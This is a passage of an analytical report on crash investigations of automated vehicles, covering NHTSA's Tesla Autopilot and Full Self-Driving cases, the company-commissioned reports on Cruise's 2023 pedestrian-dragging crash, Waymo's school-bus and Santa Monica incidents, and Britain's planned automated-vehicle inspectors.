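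In February 2019, NHTSA responded to the reanalysis by saying that it was reviewing it "with interest". In a statement quoted by Electrek, Tesla objected that the reanalysis had dismissed the data from all but 5,714 of the cars, which represented about 0.5 percent of the miles Teslas had driven by then. The group is small, but these were the only cars whose crash rates anyone could calculate without guessing, and miles driven since 2016 cannot correct a claim based on earlier data. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, described the 40 percent figure as an overworked agency's rough calculation that "probably took on greater significance than anyone intended" (Insurance Journal, 2019).

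Even with perfect mileage data, neither analysis could show whether using Autosteer prevents crashes. Both counted all miles driven after installation, whether or not Autosteer was on. Some of the miles before installation were driven when the cars also lacked automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, so those features could have caused part of any fall in the crash rate. Quality Control Systems pointed out that NHTSA could have compared the cars with the same models without Autopilot, but had not asked Tesla for data on them.

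Measuring how using Autosteer affects crash rates would require crash and mileage data with the system on and off, on similar roads. Tesla began publishing crash rates with Autopilot on and off in 2018. For the last quarter of that year, it reported one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.6 million miles without it. But Tesla intended Autosteer for highways, where cars crash less often per mile than on city streets, so the difference in roads could explain much of the gap.

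### The second Autopilot investigation

NHTSA opened another investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer had been involved with stationary emergency vehicles. This time it moved to an engineering analysis, in June 2022. When it closed the case in April 2024, NHTSA (2024) had reviewed 956 crashes. It set aside 489, for example because the other driver was at fault or there was too little data, and sorted the remaining 467 into three types:

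- In 211, the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car lost grip, for example on a wet road.
- In 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, and the car left the road.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. In 109 of the crashes into something ahead, investigators had enough data to work out how long the hazard had been visible. It was visible for five seconds or more in 59 crashes, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. In one of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Tesla hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway, as in Williston.

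NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a "weak driver engagement system" with a system that drivers could use very freely, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". The NTSB had reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The law on foreseeable misuse had not changed, but NHTSA now had hundreds of crashes to examine, and it judged Tesla's safeguards by what drivers did. Many of the drivers who crashed had met Tesla's requirements for staying engaged, so the requirements were inadequate.

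In 2017 NHTSA found Tesla's automatic braking typical of the industry and treated the name "Autopilot" as outside the scope of the case. In 2024 it called Tesla an "industry outlier" and criticised the name for suggesting that the driver was not in control. NHTSA did not base the comparison on crash counts alone, because Tesla's cars report crashes automatically and most competitors' cars do not.

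### The recall and its follow-up

Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, while NHTSA's investigation was still open. Tesla said in the recall report that it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was acting "in the interest of resolving" the case. It sent the cars a software update with larger warnings, stricter monitoring when drivers turned Autopilot on or approached traffic lights and stop signs, and a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. Drivers could still use Autopilot on roads other than controlled-access highways. By January 2026, almost 99 percent of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

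On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a new one into whether the update was adequate. In a letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA (2024) told Tesla that it had found 20 crashes of the same three types in cars with the update. In its tests, covering the driver-facing camera made no difference to when the warnings started. One of the changes let drivers turn Autopilot on with a single pull of the stalk, to reduce confusion about whether it was active. This change was optional on existing cars, and drivers could reverse it. Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies automated driving safety, told Transport Topics that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

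The 20 crashes show that the update did not prevent all such crashes. To measure how much it reduced them, NHTSA needed to know how far drivers had travelled with Autopilot on before and after the update. In the letter, it asked Tesla for this mileage and for the mileage with Autopilot off, both of which were missing from its 2017 comparison.

### Full Self-Driving since 2024

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility after four crashes. On 18 March 2026 it moved the case to an engineering analysis. Chakraborty (2026), in a trade press report, put the number of cars covered at 3.2 million, up from 2.4 million. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

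Tesla began removing radar from its driver-assistance systems in 2021 and now relies on cameras. Its software is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver. NHTSA (2026) found that in the crashes it had reviewed, the software gave no warning until immediately before impact, if at all. Tesla began working on an improvement on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspected there were more such crashes, because limitations in how Tesla labelled its data had kept the company from identifying them consistently.

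In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent Tesla a long list of questions, with answers due by 12 August. As in the Williston case, it asked what misuse Tesla had considered in designing the system, but this time it also asked for any research on how quickly drivers react when they have to take over. It quoted 15 public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk and asked whether each was accurate. One was Musk's reply, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", to a driver who had asked whether it was now possible to text while using Full Self-Driving.

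NHTSA also asked for the miles driven each month in every mode, including manual driving. Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential, as NHTSA kept the Autosteer data until the lawsuit. Outsiders still have trouble checking the public record because federal crash records on Tesla contain redactions, as *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November.

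## The company-commissioned investigation of Cruise's October 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. The fullest account comes from two firms hired by Cruise, the taxi's operator. General Motors (GM) owned about 79 percent of Cruise, which had carried passengers in driverless cars in the city since 2021. Cruise (2024) released both firms' reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides.

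### The crash second by second

At about 9:29 p.m. the taxi, a modified Chevrolet Bolt with nobody aboard, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, apparently because of oncoming traffic.

The table combines figures from the engineering report with the timeline Phil Koopman pieced together from both reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

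| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| -7.9 | 5.5 | The woman stepped into the crosswalk as the taxi accelerated towards it |
| -5.3 | 13.5 | She left the taxi's lane |
| -4.7 | 15 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane |
| -2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| -0.78 | 18.4 | She landed in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of the point of impact |
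| -0.25 | 19.1 | The taxi began to brake and steer right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi hit her, and its left front wheel then ran over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stopped |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | It moved off again with her underneath |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stopped for good, about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. The police report called that driver "most at fault" and also cited the pedestrian.

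### Who investigated, and what Cruise asked them

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, to find out what the company had told regulators and other officials about the crash. The firm's clients were Cruise, its holding company and GM. Cruise gave the firm unlimited access to staff and records. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It did not interview any of the regulators, and its report did not cover the safety of the cars.

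Exponent, an engineering consultancy, looked for the technical cause. Its staff inspected the car, replayed the recorded data frame by frame, questioned Cruise's engineers and read Cruise's earlier analysis. Exponent relied on the company's data and warned that it could not guarantee their accuracy or completeness.

Exponent also did not examine Cruise's overall safety systems and culture, so neither firm covered a subject that took up much of the NTSB's Tempe report. For example, Quinn Emanuel's report records Cruise's decision not to ground its fleet but does not judge it. The day after the crash, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

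### Why the taxi pulled over

Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed to the crash. The taxi first detected the woman 38 seconds before hitting her and correctly classified her as a pedestrian, which Uber's software never did with Elaine Herzberg. By 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths the taxi's software predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either path would cross the taxi's, not whether the woman and the Nissan might collide with each other.

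After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently. It last recognised her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact, and it braked because it had detected something occupying the road ahead. It then made a series of errors:

1. The collision detector registered an impact and used the last tracked positions of nearby objects to work out where on the car it had happened.
2. Just before impact, the only part of the woman in view of the relevant lidar sensors was a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and recorded a side impact.
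3. The software treated a side impact as less severe than a frontal one, so it chose to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it moved off to find a place to stop.

Exponent concluded that the root cause of the dragging was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, and that the map error contributed. The software's trouble classifying the pedestrian did not matter at this stage, because after a collision the software treated anything other than a vehicle as a person.

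The taxi's software never recognised that someone was underneath. The taxi stopped because her body was holding back one of its wheels, which the software treated as a fault in the car. Otherwise it could have continued for up to 100 feet. Her lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

Koopman puts more of the blame on the decision to let the car move again. The taxi set off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, although it had just hit something it was designed to treat as a person. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Requiring the car to wait for them would probably have prevented the dragging, whatever the sensors had missed. Waiting would have blocked traffic, which the city had often criticised Cruise's cars for doing,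 but Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It said with the updated version, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

### Whether the taxi or a human driver could have avoided her

Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided the woman completely if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment she landed in its lane. The taxi began braking about half a second after that. Exponent did not calculate how much the force of the impact would have dropped if the taxi had braked earlier.

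Exponent also concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, but its own figures suggest that it was avoidable. At that moment the taxi was about 75 feet from the point where it later hit her, and it needed little more than 20 feet to stop. Cruise went further when it announced the findings, writing that its car "unavoidably struck her".

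Exponent assumed that a human driver would take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. The total exceeds the 2.9 seconds between the two impacts, so Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. This appears to repeat the error in the NTSB's Tempe calculation, which overstated how far a car travels while braking.

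At the taxi's speeds, a driver who reacted to the Nissan's impact in 2 seconds and then braked hard would have stopped about 9 feet short of the woman. A driver who took 2.5 seconds would have hit her at reduced speed. Exponent's conclusion therefore holds for slower drivers and for anyone who reacted only when she landed in the lane, but not for a quick driver who saw the first collision. Exponent noted, however, that glare or the car's windscreen pillar could have kept some drivers from seeing it.

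Koopman also criticises the taxi for speeding up before either collision. It gained 8 mph in the 2.6 seconds the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down "or take any other action" needed to protect the person, so it is arguable whether the taxi broke the law. Koopman's stronger point is that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It accepts the taxi's acceleration towards a pedestrian because the software's prediction was confident, but judges the taxi's late braking against that of an ordinary human driver.

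### What Cruise showed the regulators

As far as Quinn Emanuel could establish, Cruise's managers did not know about the dragging on the night of the crash. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood and seen skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the taxi, but this information did not reach them. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the taxi's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in the company's crisis channel. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the whole event.

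Cruise planned to play the video to officials and answer their questions, an approach that staff described as letting the video "speak for itself".

| Audience on 3 October | What happened | When Cruise handed over the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Cruise played the video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | No handover reported |
| NHTSA | The video kept cutting out, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | The same afternoon |
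| DMV | Most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video with interruptions; the DMV said that the footage ended at the first stop | 13 October |
| Public Utilities Commission, by telephone | Cruise did not mention the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether it offered the video | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The video played without problems, officials asked why the car had moved, and Cruise answered | No handover reported |
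| Reporters | Cruise showed a clip without the dragging | Never, according to Quinn Emanuel |

A forensic check of the presenter's computer could not show which video the DMV had seen. Quinn Emanuel judged that Cruise had probably played the full video but officials had probably missed the end. The DMV's later requests give this some support. On 13 October, when Cruise showed a different video, an official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. But this account comes from Cruise's employees, and Quinn Emanuel did not ask the officials what they remembered.

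Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise should have described the dragging in words at every meeting. It also criticised Cruise's written reports under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, on 3 October, and out of the follow-up due after ten days. It added the dragging on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

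### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel attributed these failures to poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive them. It argued mainly that Cruise was unlikely to have hidden the dragging from the DMV while discussing it with the city and sending NHTSA the full video.

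That is a good argument against a company-wide plan, but individuals may still have been glad not to raise the subject. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that there was relief after the DMV meeting because officials had not noticed the dragging. One had heard that a colleague said "we dodged a bullet".

The omission of the dragging from the written report to NHTSA is harder to explain as an oversight. Quinn Emanuel stressed that a paralegal had drafted the report with little supervision, and the paralegal said he had not known about the dragging. But Cruise's deputy general counsel knew, and according to notes from a meeting that morning, she had called it the "biggest issue candidly". Koopman points out that she and the communications director both approved the draft.

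Cruise's dealings with the press look worse. Senior managers learned of the dragging on the morning of 3 October, discussed correcting the company's first statement, and decided not to. Its press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that Cruise's misleading of the public became intentional at some point, and that Quinn's report provides compelling evidence of this but understates it in its conclusions. The managers' decision not to correct the statement supports that reading.

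Prosecutors later judged the written report more harshly than Quinn Emanuel had. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. A company may accept such a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove what any one employee intended. But it is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding that nobody had set out to mislead regulators.

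### Penalties and the end of the service

The DMV gave two grounds for suspending Cruise's permit on 24 October 2023: Cruise had not disclosed the dragging, and the taxi's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's cars could respond safely in incidents involving a pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" caused by how Cruise had dealt with regulators. This explanation accounts for only the first ground, and the firm's mandate did not cover the second.

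Cruise then stopped its driverless operations in every city. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Vogt had resigned and that the company had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff.

The financial penalties came to about $2.1 million:

- **State regulator:** Cruise paid $112,500 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. It had first offered $75,000.
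- **NHTSA:** NHTSA's *Consent Order* of 26 September 2024 imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. It also required Cruise to report regularly for two years on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports and had to add details to four of them.
- **Federal prosecutors:** Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms.

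In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move the work into its own driver-assistance programme. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. By then Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service because of the crash, but it is unclear from GM's stated reasons how much that affected the decision.

### How it compares with an NTSB investigation

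Cruise paid for its investigation and set the questions, whereas the NTSB is publicly funded and decides for itself what to examine. Both kinds of investigation depend on the company for data, but in the Tempe case the NTSB could check parts of Uber's account against outside records and use its findings to examine how Uber was managed.

The NTSB also published far more technical detail than Cruise did. Its Tempe reports list the number and range of Uber's sensors and every change in how the software labelled Herzberg. Cruise removed much of Exponent's analysis before releasing it. Smith notes that the company blacked out even the number of cameras on the car. Outsiders can learn that Cruise's software lost track of the woman, but they cannot follow how this happened step by step, as they can with Uber's software.

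Quinn Emanuel's investigation for Cruise had some advantages over the NTSB's Tempe investigation. It took three months rather than twenty, and its report quotes at length from the private messages of employees and Cruise's own lawyers. The NTSB's report, by contrast, does not mention Robbie Miller's warning email.

The firm treated GM differently. Smith points out that it quotes nothing from inside GM, which was also its client, and gives almost no detail of GM's dealings with Cruise. The firm says that GM urged Cruise to disclose the dragging in the later report, but not who at GM did so or what they said.

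Lawyer-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, covered Quinn Emanuel's report until Cruise waived it. On 12 January 2024, before Cruise's board had received the report, a judge at the Public Utilities Commission ordered the company to attach it to a settlement filing due by the end of the month. Cruise later presented publication as its board's decision, made for transparency.

The waiver covered the report and the in-house lawyers' messages about the crash from the first month after it. It did not cover Cruise's communications with Quinn Emanuel, its consultants or GM. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the clients influenced the report's wording, whereas the NTSB publishes what parties propose to it. Publishing the report also helped Cruise, because prosecutors listed the internal investigation and its release among their reasons for agreeing to the settlement.

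The NTSB has published no report on the Cruise crash, and it is unclear from the public record whether the agency considered investigating it. The NTSB does not choose crashes by severity alone. In 2026 it was investigating one in which a Waymo robotaxi hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing only minor injuries.

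## Investigating vehicles that carry no driver

At Tempe, investigators could examine the operator's phone, sleep and glances away from the road. When a driverless taxi crashes, they have no driver to examine and must rely on its sensor logs, the records of staff who assist it remotely, and the history of its software releases, nearly all of which the operating company holds. The company can also replace the software across its fleet within days, so the version that failed may be gone before an investigation starts.

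US data-recording rules do little to help investigators of driverless-vehicle crashes, and the automation data that the NTSB asked for in March 2026 would cover only Level 2 cars.

### The Las Vegas shuttle

The NTSB's first investigation of an automated driving system involved a shuttle with no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals, though an attendant was aboard. On 8 November 2017, the shuttle, built by the French company Navya, was carrying seven passengers round a 0.6-mile loop in Las Vegas. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), a lorry was reversing into an alley ahead, and the shuttle stopped about 3 metres away, as Navya had programmed it to. The lorry kept reversing, and its front tyre hit the shuttle 11 seconds later.

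The attendant had pressed an emergency stop button when the shuttle was already moving at less than 1 mph. He and the passengers then waved at the lorry driver. He could have sounded the horn or moved the shuttle with a hand-held controller, but it was in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual control but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was also the policy of Keolis, the company running the shuttle. Yet when Keolis applied to import the vehicle, it had told NHTSA that trained drivers would be able to take control if needed.

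Investigators could still interview the attendant and the lorry driver. They also put the lorry back in position and confirmed that its driver could have seen the shuttle. They used Navya's incident report to establish what the shuttle had detected. According to the report, the shuttle's sensors picked up the lorry at 45 metres and tracked it continuously.

The Board wrote that video from the shuttle and from a separate Keolis camera confirmed Navya's report. Video can confirm when the shuttle stopped and when the lorry hit it, but not when its sensors detected the lorry. The Board described the shuttle's lidar as having a range of 40 metres in ideal conditions, which is less than the detection distance Navya reported. The shuttle's cameras may account for the difference, but the Board did not discuss it. The difference mattered little here because the shuttle stopped in time.

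The Board found that the probable cause was the lorry driver reversing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away for him to finish. It listed the attendant's "not being in a position to take manual control" as a contributing factor. In response, Keolis had attendants take out the controller at the start of each trip.

The cause statement is fair to the lorry driver, but it leaves out the shuttle's design. Most drivers would have sounded the horn or backed away if a lorry had been reversing towards them for 11 seconds. The shuttle's software did neither, and the Board treated this as a matter of where the attendant kept the controller. Without an attendant, the Board would have had to consider what the software should have done after stopping.

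### Waymo and the Austin school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. The NTSB is investigating a series of incidents in Austin in which Waymo's cars drove past school buses that were showing their stop signals. Texas requires drivers to stop for these buses.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report of 3 March, describes a case involving an empty Waymo car. On the morning of 12 January 2026, the car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it. The software sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a prompt asking "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus,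 and nobody was hurt.

The bus had several cameras, including ones on its stop arms that photograph passing vehicles. The Board admitted the school district as a party alongside Waymo, so this investigation, unlike the Ford investigations, has a second party with its own evidence and a reason to question the manufacturer's account. However, the district's cameras cannot show the communication between the car and Michigan, so the Board depends on Waymo for that evidence.

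School Bus Fleet (2026), a trade publication, reported that investigators had found a remote assistance error. The agent's answer was certainly wrong, but the Board has not yet assigned a cause, and its preliminary report leaves several things open:

- what images the agent saw, and for how long;
- whether the software had recognised the flashing lights and stop arms itself;
- why one answer was enough to make a car that had correctly stopped drive on.

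The last of these matters most. The Board cites an SAE definition that limits remote assistance to information or advice, so the software was still driving. In earlier cases, the Board named the person whose job was to watch the road. Here it will have to decide how much responsibility belongs to someone in another state who answered one question, and how much to the design of a system that acted on the answer.

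### The software fix and what followed it

The earlier Austin incidents seem to have had a different cause. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2025. In its opening document, NHTSA (2025) noted that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company's software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. After that, the software could misidentify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on.

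| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deployed the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slowed to 5 mph, then passed a bus |
| October | Waymo's engineers identified the fault |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo filed the recall |
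| 12 January 2026 | The remote agent answered "No" |
| 25 March | Another Waymo car passed a bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked |

The district's video shows a car passing a bus, but nobody outside Waymo could have worked out that a change to the prediction software caused it. The filing is Waymo's own account and describes the fault only in general terms.

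The counts of incidents also differ. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The school district had documented 19 illegal passes by 24 November, though some may not have led to citations or may have had other causes. In an email that day, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

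According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

NHTSA's finding shows that the fix did not end the problem, but it does not show that the fix failed to correct the fault it was meant for. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, and nearly a year then passed before NHTSA opened the query, so there was far more time for incidents after the fix. The January case also involved a remote agent, which the recall filing does not mention. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reported that the total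 count is not public, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging if true, but a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

The NTSB has added the 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). On its usual timetable, the Board would publish its final report in 2027 or early 2028.

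### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into a side street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

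A Waymo agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road. This order of events was better than in the Cruise crash, where the taxi moved off before remote staff could intervene.

The Board has video from the car and from a school surveillance camera, and Waymo and the Santa Monica police are parties to the investigation. The Board's preliminary report does not include an impact speed. Waymo claimed in a blog post, quoted in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School, Prompting Federal Safety Probe* (2026), that the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo also claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to EVMagz (2026).

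The comparison assumes that the human driver would have been travelling at 17 mph. That was well under the 25 mph limit, but the crash happened only about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph school zone. By the braking formula, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph in a given distance could have stopped completely in that distance from just under 16 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, a car still travelling at 15 mph would probably have stopped short of her. If so, the choice of speed mattered as much as the quick braking, though that does not make 17 mph reckless.

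Waymo also described the girl as coming from behind a "double-parked" SUV, whereas the NTSB describes the SUV as part of a queue at a stop sign. A driver who sees a line of cars outside a school at drop-off time has good reason to expect children to get out. NHTSA (2026) noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It is examining whether the software was cautious enough, in an evaluation it opened five days after the crash. The NTSB's preliminary report mentions no recall.

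### Britain's new inspectors

The NTSB has no investigators who work only on automated vehicles, but Britain is creating some. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to appoint inspectors whose main purpose is to identify and reduce the risks of these vehicles, not to establish blame. They may investigate any incident on a road that results from the presence of an authorised automated vehicle and caused or could have caused harm. They could therefore investigate an authorised car that illegally passed a school bus, even if nobody was hurt.

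Under the Act, inspectors can require anyone to hand over information. They can also search premises, operate computers and seize equipment, usually with a warrant. They can make people on the premises explain what the inspectors find, which addresses the NTSB's problem of holding logs that only the manufacturer can read. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly gives a misleading answer, can face up to two years in prison. Inspectors can also require the police to let them interview a suspect first.

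| | NTSB | British inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope on the roads | Crashes and incidents it selects, at any level of automation | Incidents involving authorised automated vehicles |
| Getting data | Subpoenas, and technical help from companies admitted as parties | Compulsory requests and searches, backed by criminal penalties |
| Evidence made public | Public docket | May publish information, with detailed rules still to come |
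| Use in court | Board reports barred from civil damages suits; factual reports allowed | Left to future regulations |
| Power to punish companies or order changes | None | None |

British inspectors' reports cannot give an opinion on who was to blame, but they may include findings from which a reader could infer it. Inspectors commit a crime if they disclose, without legal authority, information they have obtained. Companies may speak more freely under this rule, but outsiders could find it harder to check the inspectors' work. Anyone can redo the calculations for the Tempe crash from the evidence the NTSB published, but it is not yet clear whether Britain will publish as much.

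The Department for Transport's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, describes a separate enforcement body that will be able to fine companies and suspend a vehicle's authorisation. The department plans a "firewall" that prevents this body from obtaining the inspectors' evidence, so it will have to collect its own. In the United States, by contrast, NHTSA can read the NTSB's public docket.

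The inspectors will be civil servants, and the department intends to model them on Britain's air, marine and rail accident investigators, which are independent units within the department. The transport secretary appoints the inspectors and also oversees the rules for allowing these cars on the road, so they will need the same freedom to criticise the regulator that the NTSB has as a separate agency.

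The British scheme covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. It would therefore not cover crashes like those of the two Fords, whose drivers had to supervise, and probably not one like Tempe, where the car was still being tested. The scheme also leaves unsettled how inspectors could obtain evidence held abroad, and the department asked for suggestions. Remote staff need not be in the same country as the car. Navya monitored the Las Vegas shuttle from Lyon, and Waymo's agents in both 2026 cases were in Michigan.

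The inspectors' powers did not take effect when the Act passed in May 2024. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027, according to its briefing *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). By then the NTSB may have published its first findings on a car with nobody aboard.
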